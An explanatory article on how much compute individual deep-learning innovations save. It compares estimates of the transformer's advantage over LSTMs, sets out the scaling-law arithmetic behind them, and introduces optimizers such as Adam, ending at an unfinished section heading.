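# How much compute individual deep learning innovations save

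## What a compute multiplier is and how it is estimated

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from examples by adjusting the numbers inside a neural network. Large networks hold billions of these numbers, and training one takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Since the early 2010s, developers have increased that amount very quickly, and researchers have changed nearly everything else about training, including the structure of the network, the rule that adjusts its numbers, and the way the computation maps onto chips. Many of these changes let a model reach the same quality with less arithmetic. Several groups have tried to estimate how much each innovation saves, but their figures for a single innovation can differ by a factor of two or more, and much of that disagreement comes from differences in method.

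### Training a language model

Most of the evidence concerns language models, which predict text. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokenizer of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each position, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. The validation loss is the average loss over text the model never trained on. Uniform guessing over GPT-2's vocabulary would give a loss of 10.8. A loss of 5.3 corresponds to a choice among about 200 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.5 to a choice among about 33.

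The model's adjustable numbers are its parameters, and training sets them by gradient descent. At each step, the model processes a batch of text, and the training program calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss. An optimizer then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate controls the size of the move. The learning rate, the batch size and the other settings that a researcher picks in advance are called hyperparameters. The hyperparameters, architecture and optimizer together make up the recipe.

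Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that all this takes. For a transformer with N parameters and D training tokens, EleutherAI's *Transformer Math*, a guide from an open research group, gives the usual approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, the forward pass takes about 2ND FLOP, since each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes about 4ND. Training therefore takes about 6ND in total, or about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP for a model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens.

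Nearly all current language models are transformers, and most of the well-known innovations alter one part of the transformer design. A transformer keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token in the text. These vectors form the residual stream. Every block reads from the stream and adds its output back, so the contributions of early layers stay available to later ones. In an attention block, each token's vector yields a query, a key and a value. The model compares a token's query with its own key and the keys of the tokens before it, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted sum of the values. Only attention blocks pass information between positions. A feed-forward block treats each position separately, multiplying the vector by a large matrix, applying a simple nonlinear function and multiplying by a second matrix. Because attention compares every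 pair of tokens, the compute it needs grows with the square of the text's length, and 6ND omits that compute.

### The multiplier and its history

The compute multiplier of a change to a training recipe is the compute the baseline needs to reach a given performance, divided by the compute the changed recipe needs to reach it. Suppose a baseline needs 50,000 training steps to reach a validation loss of 3.5, and a variant with one component changed needs 35,000. If a step takes the same number of operations in both runs, the multiplier is 50,000 / 35,000 ≈ 1.43. This differs from the fraction of compute saved, which is 1 − 1/m for a multiplier of m, or 30% here. A multiplier of 2 means the variant needs half the compute, and a multiplier of 10 means it needs a tenth.

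Researchers were comparing the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance before the ratio was called a compute multiplier. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the image classifier whose 2012 result set off the deep-learning boom. By 2019 the best of them needed 44 times less. Hernandez and Brown chose this measure partly because accuracy scores are hard to compare. A rise from 94.99% to 99.99% is far more impressive than one from 89% to 94%, though both add five points.

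The name came three years later, from work on a different problem. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, were studying "post-training enhancements", such as teaching a finished model to use a web browser or prompting it to reason step by step. The gains showed up on unrelated benchmarks, so they needed a common currency, which they called the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). Their calculation has four steps:

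1. Measure the performance of a model that used training compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance of a model that used the same C, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that would bring the unenhanced model up to that second level.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Every training run should be compute-optimal, meaning that no other combination of model size and amount of data would reach the same performance with less compute. Otherwise, part of the ratio reflects a badly sized model rather than the innovation.

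Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so many of their values are only lower bounds. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model with access to a calculator and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on several benchmarks. They estimated that GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much compute, so they could conclude only that the CEG exceeded 20. They also warned that the CEG depends on the model family, and that an enhancement with a CEG of 5 on one benchmark may not be as useful overall as five times the compute.

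A multiplier can also vary with scale, which a single number doesn't show. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replaced the single number with a function. If the old method reaches some loss with compute C, and the new method reaches the same loss with C / f(C), then f(C) is the multiplier at C. In the invented case, f is 1.43 at the baseline's 50,000-step budget, but the example doesn't determine its value at a budget ten times larger. An innovation is scale-dependent if f changes with C, which matters most for the transformer. At some budgets f may not exist, because the new method's loss may level off above the target.

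Davidson and colleagues express the ratio as a function of the improved model's compute, while Gundlach and colleagues express it as a function of the old model's compute. This is the only difference between the two definitions, and it doesn't matter when f is constant.

### Operations, steps and hours

The invented case assumed that each step uses the same amount of compute in both versions. Suppose instead that the new component adds 10% to the operations in each step. The variant's 35,000 steps then use as much compute as 38,500 baseline steps, and the compute multiplier falls to 1.30. If the component also runs poorly on the available chips, so that each step takes 30% longer than a baseline step, reaching the target takes as long as 45,500 baseline steps, a wall-clock speedup of 1.10. A researcher could correctly report 1.43 (steps), 1.30 (compute) or 1.10 (time) for the same change.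 If the batch size changes as well, the savings in steps and tokens also differ, because a step with twice the batch size processes twice as many tokens.

Training time depends on how many operations a run requires and how many the hardware completes per second. Some innovations change only the operations completed per second. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of FlashAttention, a faster way of running attention on a graphics processor (GPU). It cuts time and energy without changing the operation count, so its compute multiplier is 1 by definition, regardless of how much money it saves.

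The estimated saving can vary widely depending on whether it is measured in epochs (passes through the training data), operations or dollars. Hernandez and Brown found that GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, reached AlexNet's accuracy in one eleventh as many epochs. Each epoch took about 2.6 times as many operations, so the overall compute multiplier was 4.3. For the higher accuracy of another network, ResNet-50, they found a tenfold drop in operations. Entrants in a public competition, DAWNBench, cut the dollar cost of reaching that same accuracy 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. The drop in dollar cost also reflects better chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of the hardware, so it cannot be used as a measure of algorithmic gain.

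### Where the estimates come from

The easiest way to estimate a multiplier is to find two published training runs that reached similar performance and divide one's compute by the other's. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* for the innovations they surveyed, taking compute as proportional to active parameters times training steps. This method can cover models far too large for a university group to train, but models from different papers usually differ in more than one respect. For example, Sanderson and colleagues compare the GPU-hours of models from two companies that used different chips and many different algorithms. They acknowledge these confounders, and they cannot correct for differences in training data either. The published figures are also biased, because people who introduce a method have a strong incentive to emphasize what is new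 about it, as Hernandez and Brown point out.

Statistical fits use many historical models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and started from a standard scaling law:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here E is the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of the text, and the other two terms shrink as parameters and data grow. To represent better algorithms, they let a later model's parameters and data count for more, at a rate that compounds every year. In the resulting fit, the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved roughly every eight months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. To isolate the transformer's effect, they added a factor that lowers every transformer's loss by the same proportion and converted the difference into compute through C ≈ 6ND.

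This method has the advantage of using models people built in practice, across eight orders of magnitude of compute, but it struggles to attribute gains to individual innovations. Developers adopted better algorithms and used more compute in the same years, so the effects of the two are hard to separate, and the effect of a single innovation is hard to detect. Even for the transformer, the 95% interval spans more than a factor of ten. Ho and colleagues say that their model cannot reliably estimate the gains from specific innovations and that experiments are better suited to this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a simpler check on the same kind of data, which finds the first model to reach a given level of capability and then looks for later models that reached it with less compute. This gives a rate of improvement for the whole field that combines the effects of every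 change since the first model.

An ablation isolates the effect of one change by training two models that differ in a single component and comparing the compute each needs to reach a chosen loss. The result holds for one model size, one dataset and one target, and small decisions about how it is measured can change it a lot. Many of the networks that Hernandez and Brown trained reached AlexNet's accuracy for the first time at exactly epoch 31, because the standard schedule cut the learning rate tenfold at that point. Smoothing the schedule often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four without meaningfully changing final performance. AlexNet itself came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, and ending its training there would have reduced the headline figure from 44 to 30.

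The invented case has a similar problem if the learning rate is scheduled to fall until step 50,000, because the variant then reaches the target at step 35,000 without the final decay. A run planned for 35,000 steps would probably have done better, so 1.43 is probably an underestimate.

Tuning can bias an ablation in either direction. If a researcher searches for the best learning rate for a new method but leaves the baseline at its default, the measured gain includes the effect of the search. A method that shows no gain in one ablation may also show a gain under different training conditions. Canon layers, small additions that mix the vectors of neighboring tokens, showed no gain in an earlier large-scale comparison. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested the same architecture with at least ten times as many tokens and a better corpus, and the model with Canon layers won every matched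 comparison of transformers. It is unclear whether the extra tokens or the better text made the difference.

Fitting curves at several sizes costs more and covers more ground. The researcher trains each method at a range of budgets, keeps the runs that set a new lowest loss as compute grows, and fits a scaling law to them, usually L = E + A·C^(−α). The multiplier at a given loss is the ratio of the compute at which the two curves reach it. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026) follows this procedure for three optimizers, with no constant term, and reads the savings at a loss of 2.635, inside the fitted range. The three scaling exponents are nearly identical at about 0.05, so in effect the curves differ only in the coefficient A. The algebra is then short. Setting A_old·C^(−α) equal to A_new·(C/f)^(−α) gives

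f = (A_old / A_new)^(1/α)

C has dropped out, so the multiplier is the same at every scale. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) proves this for scaling laws with shared exponents and reports measured multipliers between 1.13 and 1.29 at four scales, with no trend. When the exponents differ, C stays in the formula and the innovation is scale-dependent.

When the exponent α is small, the multiplier is very sensitive to small differences in loss. At α = 0.05, the power 1/α is 20, so a method that lowers the loss by 1% has a multiplier of about 1.22. A 0.5% difference in loss, which a slightly mistuned learning rate might cause, corresponds to about 10% of compute.

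A compute multiplier can also be estimated without a power law. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) joins the baseline's losses at successive model sizes with straight lines and reads off the compute at which the baseline would match the new optimizer. Beyond the largest run, the line continues at its last slope, so a multiplier read there is an extrapolation, which deserves suspicion with any kind of curve. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) notes that techniques that help small models can stop helping large ones, and that hyperparameters that scale badly with model size worsen the fitted law itself. A baseline whose tuning gets worse as it grows could therefore make an ordinary innovation look like one that improves with scale.

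### The Sanderson and Gundlach experiments

Two studies have run such experiments on a range of familiar innovations. Sanderson and colleagues, at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, added ablations on nanoGPT to their survey. NanoGPT is a compact public reimplementation of GPT-2. Gundlach and colleagues, who revised their paper in November 2026, ran both ablations and scaling curves. OpenWebText and C4, the datasets in the table, are large collections of web text.

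| | Sanderson and colleagues | Gundlach and colleagues: ablations | Gundlach and colleagues: scaling curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 50 million and 110 million | 3.6 million | 1.6–29 million (transformers), 1.6–20.5 million (LSTMs) |
| Data | OpenWebText | C4 | C4 |
| Length of run | 50,000 steps | 20 tokens per parameter | 40 tokens per parameter |
| Learning rate | no search per variant described | at least three candidates per variant | set from model size, separately for each architecture |
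| Target loss | 3.799 (smaller model), 3.542 (larger) | 5.3 | any loss on the fitted curves |

Josephson (2025), a co-author, writes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the Chicago team favored algorithms that recur across successive GPT, BERT, LLaMA and DeepSeek models and that it had the resources to implement. (Josephson mentions one model of about 165 million parameters, while the revised paper has the two sizes in the table.) The measurement works like the invented case. The target is the baseline's loss after 50,000 steps, and the multiplier is 50,000 divided by the number of steps the variant needs to reach it. If the variant never reaches that loss, Sanderson and colleagues use the variant's own best loss as the target and compare how many steps each model took to reach it. A multiplier from this fallback therefore refers to a higher loss than the others do.

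They treat compute per step as constant within each model size, though they note elsewhere that one of their variants slightly reduces it. They recorded the loss only every 500 steps, and they trained for a twelfth of the about 600,000 steps that full-size nanoGPT needs to converge. They report multipliers to three decimal places, but probably only the first is meaningful.

Gundlach and colleagues start from a modern transformer and revert or swap one component at a time. Their ablations therefore measure the effect of removing a component, whereas the Chicago experiments measure the effect of adding one to a plainer model. The two effects can differ because components interact. By the 6ND rule, each run used about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, some eight million times less than the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP that Gundlach and colleagues use to represent a 2023 training budget. For every variant, they tried the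 default learning rate, one higher and one lower, and they widened the search when the default did not perform best. The target loss of 5.3 is the lowest that all the variants reached, so it depends on the weakest variant.

They tuned the runs behind their scaling curves more carefully. For each architecture, they used short runs to test eight learning rates at each of eleven model widths, then fitted a line that predicts the best rate from the number of parameters. They doubled the tokens per parameter to 40 so that no run would end before its compute-optimal point, and they fixed the irreducible loss at 1.9. The 95% intervals on the fitted exponents are ±0.001 at most.

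Those intervals cover only the scatter of the points around the curve. Gundlach and colleagues note that undiscovered "golden" hyperparameters could shrink the gaps they measured or change the exponents, and they found very little earlier work on how LSTMs scale. The estimates also rely on a long extrapolation, since the 2023 budget is more than 60,000 times the compute of the largest transformer run, which used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. In a sensitivity test, Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in each direction, holding the predicted loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. Their extrapolated total for all innovations together fell by a factor of seven in one direction and rose by a factor of nearly eleven in the other.

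## The transformer in place of recurrent networks

Before the transformer appeared in 2017, the standard network for language was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a kind of recurrent network. Estimates of how much the transformer reduces compute relative to its predecessors range from a factor of about 7 to more than 1,000. They differ partly because the studies use different baselines and methods, and partly because the transformer's advantage seems to grow with the amount of compute.

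### How each network reads a text

An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries two vectors along as it goes: a cell state c, which is its memory, and a hidden state h, from which it makes its predictions. At token t, it combines the token's vector with the previous hidden state and computes four new vectors. One of them holds new content. The other three are gates, whose entries lie between 0 and 1. The forget gate sets how much of the old memory stays, the input gate sets how much new content enters, and the output gate sets how much of the memory passes into the hidden state:

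c_t = forget ⊙ c_(t−1) + input ⊙ new content

h_t = output ⊙ tanh(c_t)

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and tanh maps each value into the range from −1 to 1. Each of the four vectors has its own weight matrix. Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, count 4u(2u + 1) parameters for a layer with u units.

A recurrent network cannot start the update for token 500 until it has finished the update for token 499. A chip can process many texts at once, but it has to process the tokens of each text in order. To be available at token 500, information from the first token must also survive 499 updates to a fixed-size memory.

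Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed this chain. They stacked the queries, keys and values of all positions into three matrices, Q, K and V, and computed attention for the whole text at once:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The product QKᵀ holds a score for every pair of positions, and the softmax function turns each row of scores into the attention weights. Dividing the scores by √d, where d is the length of a key, keeps them from growing so large that the gradients almost vanish. A language model sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which gives them zero weight, so each prediction depends only on earlier tokens. The full text is available during training, so the model can process every position in parallel. When it generates text, it still produces one token at a time.

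In a self-attention layer, information from any token can reach any later token in one step, however long the text is. In a recurrent layer, both the number of sequential steps and the longest path between two tokens grow with the length of the text. The number of operations in self-attention grows with the square of the text's length, but Vaswani and colleagues note that it is still smaller than in a recurrent layer when the text has fewer tokens than each token's vector has entries.

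Sanderson and colleagues call the transformer "compute-dependent", their term for scale-dependent, and name parallelism as its key benefit. Parallel processing matters more in large training runs because it keeps many chips busy, but it saves time without reducing the number of operations, so on its own it would leave the compute multiplier at 1, as with FlashAttention. For the multiplier to grow with scale, the transformer has to learn more from each additional operation than the LSTM does. Direct access to earlier tokens is a plausible reason, though the estimates below don't test it. With this access, a larger model with more data can learn subtler links between distant words, while an LSTM has to keep information about earlier words in a fixed-size memory.

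### Estimates from the 2017 translation results

Sanderson and colleagues put the multiplier at 20 to 50, using the results that Vaswani and colleagues published for translation from English into German and French. Quality is measured in BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations (higher is better). The low end is 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP divided by 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 23, and the high end is 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP divided by 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 52.

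The division is right, but the baseline is poorly suited to a comparison with recurrent networks, because both older figures belong to ConvS2S, a convolutional network with no recurrence. Sanderson and colleagues also label the 7.7 × 10¹⁹ figure as English–French, while Vaswani and colleagues list it under English–German. The label matters because the smaller transformer beat every older system at translating into German but scored below all the older systems listed for French.

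Both figures are also for ensembles, which combine the predictions of several trained models. The ConvS2S ensemble used eight times the compute of a single ConvS2S model and scored about one BLEU point higher. The original results also include GNMT, Google's recurrent translation system, so the same division can be done using single models and a recurrent baseline.

| Older system | German: BLEU, and its compute relative to the smaller transformer (27.3 BLEU) | French: BLEU, and its compute relative to the larger transformer (41.8 BLEU) |
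|---|---|---|
| ConvS2S, ensemble | 26.36, 23× | 41.29, 52× |
| ConvS2S, single model | 25.16, 2.9× | 40.46, 6.5× |
| GNMT, ensemble | 26.30, 55× | 41.16, 48× |
| GNMT, single model | 24.6, 7.0× | 39.92, 6.1× |

The recurrent ensembles used about 50 times as much compute as the transformers, and the single recurrent models used 6 or 7 times as much. The single-model ratios are too low as estimates of the compute saved, because the transformers scored about two to three points higher than GNMT. The ensemble ratios are probably too high, because a larger single recurrent model, which the results don't include, might have gained those points with less compute than an ensemble.

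The compute figures are also rough. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied training time by the number of GPUs and by an assumed speed for each type of GPU. For the smaller transformer, 12 hours on eight GPUs, each running at 9.5 trillion operations per second, comes to 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. If a recurrent network left its chips partly idle, this method would count operations that never ran. The ratios therefore mix a compute multiplier with a wall-clock speedup.

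### Whether Ho's estimate is 7 or 60

Ho and colleagues fitted their statistical model to 103 transformers and 127 other language models, most of them recurrent. They found that the transformer lowers the reducible loss by 4.6%, with a 95% interval from 3.0% to 7.0%. In their fit, loss falls so slowly with compute that achieving the same reduction through compute alone would take 7.2 times as much at a budget of 10²⁵ FLOP, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. At 10²² FLOP it would take 6.6 times as much. Epoch AI, the research group that led the study, equates the gain with almost two years of algorithmic progress.

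Gundlach and colleagues, however, credit Ho and colleagues with an estimate of 60. The number most likely comes from a sentence in which Ho and colleagues cite Hernandez and Brown, who found that a 2017 transformer matched Seq2Seq, a recurrent translation model from 2014, with 61 times less compute. That comparison covers only two systems, three years apart, so it includes whatever else had improved in translation between them. Ho and colleagues' own estimate is 7.2, which is an average over many language models, and a separate term in their fit accounts for general progress over time.

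Ho and colleagues' result is little evidence of whether the multiplier depends on scale, because they applied the same 4.6% to every transformer, which lets the multiplier move only from 6.6 to 7.2 over a thousandfold increase in compute. They also tried versions in which the scaling exponents could vary, and these predicted held-out models almost as well. They did not control for how much text each model could use as context, and they note that evaluations with more than 1,000 tokens of context may show a larger gain for transformers.

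### The fitted curves and the choice of budget

The scaling curves of Gundlach and colleagues cover an LSTM, a modern transformer and a "retro" transformer, which approximates the 2017 design by reverting four of the modern one's components. With C in FLOP and an irreducible loss of 1.9, the fits are:

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

Early-style transformer: L − 1.9 = 74.9 · C^(−0.089)

The transformer has the larger exponent, so its loss falls faster and the multiplier grows with compute. The multiplier at the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP depends on which network gets that budget.

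Suppose the LSTM gets it:

1. Its loss above the floor is 39.7 · (1.3 × 10²²)^(−0.067) ≈ 1.31.
2. The transformer reaches the same loss with (74.9 / 1.31)^(1/0.089) ≈ 5.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.
3. The multiplier is 1.3 × 10²² / 5.6 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 230.

Now suppose the transformer gets it:

1. Its loss above the floor is 74.9 · (1.3 × 10²²)^(−0.089) ≈ 0.81.
2. The LSTM reaches the same loss with (39.7 / 0.81)^(1/0.067) ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
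3. The multiplier is 1.8 × 10²⁵ / 1.3 × 10²² ≈ 1,400.

Both numbers follow from the same two curves. A transformer would need 230 times less compute to match an LSTM trained on a 2023 budget, while an LSTM would need 1,400 times more to match a 2023 transformer.

Gundlach and colleagues define their multiplier as a function of the old method's compute. That definition would give 230, but their published figure for this part of the gain is 1,309, the product of 352 for the change of architecture and 3.7 for a better balance between model size and data. This matches the calculation that assigns the budget to the transformer. The difference from 1,400 is within rounding error, since changing the LSTM exponent by up to half a unit in its last printed digit gives results from about 900 to 2,200. Their total of 3,360 for all innovations through 2023 depends on the same choice, and assigning the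 budget to the LSTM would make the architecture's share about six times smaller.

The gap between the two readings widens with scale. These values all come from the published fits:

| Budget (FLOP) | Multiplier if the LSTM has the budget | Multiplier if the transformer has the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 4 | 6 |
| 10¹⁷ | 13 | 29 |
| 10¹⁹ | 40 | 130 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 230 | 1,400 |

The largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND rule. A transformer with that budget has a multiplier of 29, meaning an LSTM would need 2.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to match it, and no LSTM in the experiment received that much. Within the range that both sets of runs cover, the largest multiplier is about 13. The multiplier of 1,400 requires extrapolating the LSTM curve by a factor of about 180 million.

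### How well the extrapolation holds up

The modern transformer's exponent is 0.093, which is 0.026 higher than the LSTM's. In their sensitivity test, Gundlach and colleagues changed this difference by 25%, or only 0.0065, yet their total moved from 3,360 to 485 in one direction and to 35,860 in the other. When they changed the exponent without holding any measured point fixed, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. Even the narrower range spans a factor of 74, but it is the better guide because the wider one includes curves that no longer fit the losses they measured.

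The LSTM exponent could plausibly be off by 0.0065, because the LSTM baseline is unusual for a scaling study. Every LSTM in the main experiment had one layer, with widths from 16 to 384 units, while the larger transformers were both wider and deeper. Gundlach and colleagues also tested two-layer LSTMs, which did worse at every size and had a smaller exponent. Droppo and Elibol, working on speech, found that LSTMs did best with about one layer for every 256 units of width, which also supports using one or two layers at these widths. By that rule, though, an LSTM with 4,096 units should have 16 layers, and the extrapolation to 10²⁵ FLOP assumes that a one-layer network would keep improving at the same rate.

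The widest LSTM has 20.5 million parameters, but 50,257 × 384 ≈ 19.3 million of them are in its vocabulary table. By Droppo and Elibol's formula, the recurrent layer has only 1.2 million. The largest transformer has about 29 million parameters, roughly 16 million of them in its 16 layers. Most of the LSTM's added compute therefore went into scoring the vocabulary, and its loss might have fallen faster if more had gone into recurrence.

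The training setup may also affect the comparison. Both networks trained on sequences of 128 tokens, but the LSTM's training program traced errors back through only 32 tokens at a time, following an established LSTM recipe. A longer window might have helped the LSTM, but longer texts might have helped the transformer even more. Gundlach and colleagues did depart from the recipe where it hurt the LSTM. They removed dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and a small LSTM's loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9.

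The transformer curve has more outside support. Its modern version has an exponent close to the 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues found in 2024 with the same tokenizer. But even this curve may not hold at large budgets. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the early-style fit predicts a loss of 2.71, while a 2022 scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to much larger transformers gives about 2.12. The difference is large, though the losses are not strictly comparable because Hoffmann and colleagues used different data and a different tokenizer.

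### Earlier evidence on scaling exponents

For several years, the main evidence suggested that architecture had no effect on the exponent. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained word-level language models on between 0.1% and 40% of a billion-word dataset and looked for the best model size for each amount of data. They compared LSTMs with recurrent highway networks, which have a very different recurrent structure. Loss fell with the amount of data at almost exactly the same rate for both, with an exponent of 0.0656. In speech recognition, recurrent systems with and without attention also had matching exponents, of about 0.299. Hestness and colleagues concluded that better architectures shift the curve down without making it steeper.

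Their experiments had no transformers, and they measured how loss falls with data instead of compute. Two architectures can have the same data exponent but different compute exponents if one needs model size to grow faster with data. In the language experiments, two-layer and four-layer LSTMs both had a data exponent of 0.0656, but the best model size grew as the amount of data to the power 0.69 for two layers and 0.78 for four. If compute is proportional to model size times data, the compute exponents are 0.0656 / 1.69 ≈ 0.039 and 0.0656 / 1.78 ≈ 0.037. This difference is small, but the difference between an LSTM and a transformer could be larger even if their data exponents were the same.

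As further support, Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bansal and colleagues, which compared translation models, including hybrids of LSTM and transformer parts, and found little difference in their data exponents. This comparison is more relevant than one between two recurrent designs, but it still concerns data rather than compute, and the hybrids kept part of the transformer.

Droppo and Elibol measured how loss fell with compute for LSTMs and transformers trained to predict upcoming audio in 23,000 hours of English voice commands. With the same irreducible loss for both, the reducible loss followed a power law in compute with an exponent of 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the transformer. Halving the reducible loss would therefore take 63.5 times as much compute with an LSTM and 33.7 times as much with a transformer. The LSTM was better at small sizes, and the transformer gained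 on it as the models grew. They describe a single learning-rate schedule, so some of the difference could come from that schedule suiting one architecture better.

These speech results support a difference in exponents, but a smaller one than Gundlach and colleagues found. The transformer's exponent was 1.18 times the LSTM's in speech and 1.33 times in language. If the ratio in language were also 1.18, and the multiplier for a transformer trained with 10¹⁷ FLOP were still 29, the multiplier for one trained with the 2023 budget would be about 240 instead of 1,400. The evidence that the transformer scales better is therefore fairly good, but the size of the gain at large budgets remains very uncertain.

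### Measuring progress when compute is also growing

Scale-dependence also complicates measurements of yearly progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025, then trains another in 2026 with better algorithms and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, the 2026 algorithms reduce the compute needed by a factor of 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3, at the new budget.

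The company could also run its 2026 algorithms at the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at the old budget is 2.5. In this example, about a quarter of the measured gain depends on the increase in compute. The choice of budget size is separate from the choice that produced 230 and 1,400. In both calculations here, the budget is the compute used by the new algorithms, and only its size changes.

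Davidson considers a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems automate AI research and improve algorithms very quickly while the stock of chips stays roughly constant. Forecasts of it often rely on past rates of algorithmic progress. If those rates include gains that appeared only because compute was growing, they are too high for a world with fixed compute. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare each model with a recent predecessor, so compute grows little between measurements, and therefore expects the correction to be small.

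The fitted LSTM and transformer curves allow a rough check of Davidson's conclusion. Tripling the transformer's compute raises its multiplier by a factor of 1.43, close to the 1.33 in Davidson's example. Raising its compute from 10¹⁷ to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP raises the multiplier by a factor of 48. The conclusion therefore looks reasonable for yearly comparisons between similar models, provided that newer innovations depend on scale no more than the transformer did. It would not hold for rates measured against an LSTM.

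Gundlach and colleagues show how misleading an old baseline can become. They consider a series of transformers that use the same algorithms and differ only in compute. The series' efficiency improves by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Tillman, August 2026) applies the same idea to the whole field, using an earlier version of the Gundlach estimates to compare two measures of progress from 2017 to 2025. With compute growing as it did historically, efficiency rises by a factor of 21,400, doubling about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency rises by a factor of 155, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of the smaller gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, so even the 13-month doubling time is a poor guide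 to the pace of progress after that switch.

Tillman argues that if most past gains needed growing compute, then progress at fixed compute should be slower than the historical trend, and a cap on the size of training runs would stay effective for longer. But larger budgets may make it possible to find algorithms that nobody can usefully test today, which makes the past a weaker guide to the future. Tillman also argues that restricting algorithmic research would be less effective while compute keeps growing, because a scale-dependent innovation becomes easier to notice as its advantage increases. For example, even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at current compute budgets.

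The transformer is only partial evidence for that last argument. In the speech experiments, the LSTM did better at small model sizes, so a researcher with a small budget could have rejected the transformer. But in the language fits, the transformer needs about six times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and the two curves cross near 3 × 10¹² FLOP, far below the smallest full training run. A small language experiment would have shown that the transformer was better, but it would have greatly understated the advantage that the fits predict at large budgets.

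## Optimizers: Adam and its successors

Transformer language models have almost always been trained with the optimizer Adam rather than the older stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Since 2023, researchers have proposed many successors to Adam, often reporting a 2x speedup over it. In retests with careful tuning, the speedup is usually between 1.1x and 1.4x. Adam's own advantage over SGD depends heavily on the batch size.

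### SGD, Adam and AdamW

SGD with momentum keeps a running sum m of a parameter's recent gradients g (the slopes of the loss with respect to that parameter) and moves the parameter w against it:

m ← βm + g

w ← w − ηm

Here η is the learning rate, and β, often between 0.9 and 0.98, sets how long old gradients affect the updates. All parameters share one learning rate, so a parameter whose gradient is 1,000 times as large moves 1,000 times as far.

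Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

The square root of v is the typical size of that parameter's gradient, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero, so Adam scales them up during the first steps to compensate. An invented first step for two parameters, with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, shows the effect:

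| | Parameter A | Parameter B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 0.002 |
| Size of SGD's change (η = 0.01) | 0.02 | 0.00002 |
| Adam's m, after scaling up | 2 | 0.002 |
| Adam's √v, after scaling up | 2 | 0.002 |
| Size of Adam's change (η = 0.001) | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Adam moves both parameters by the same amount. It also takes smaller steps when the gradient is inconsistent. If A's gradient changes to −2 at the second step, the two gradients nearly cancel in m while √v stays at 2, so A moves by only about 0.00005.

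AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step by subtracting ηλw. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, a parameter of 3 shrinks by 0.0003. Earlier implementations added the decay to the gradient, so dividing by √v weakened it for parameters with large gradients, whereas AdamW applies it separately. Gundlach and colleagues found a negligible difference between Adam and AdamW in their small runs, though weight decay matters more in some of the larger experiments below.

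### Adam's advantage over SGD

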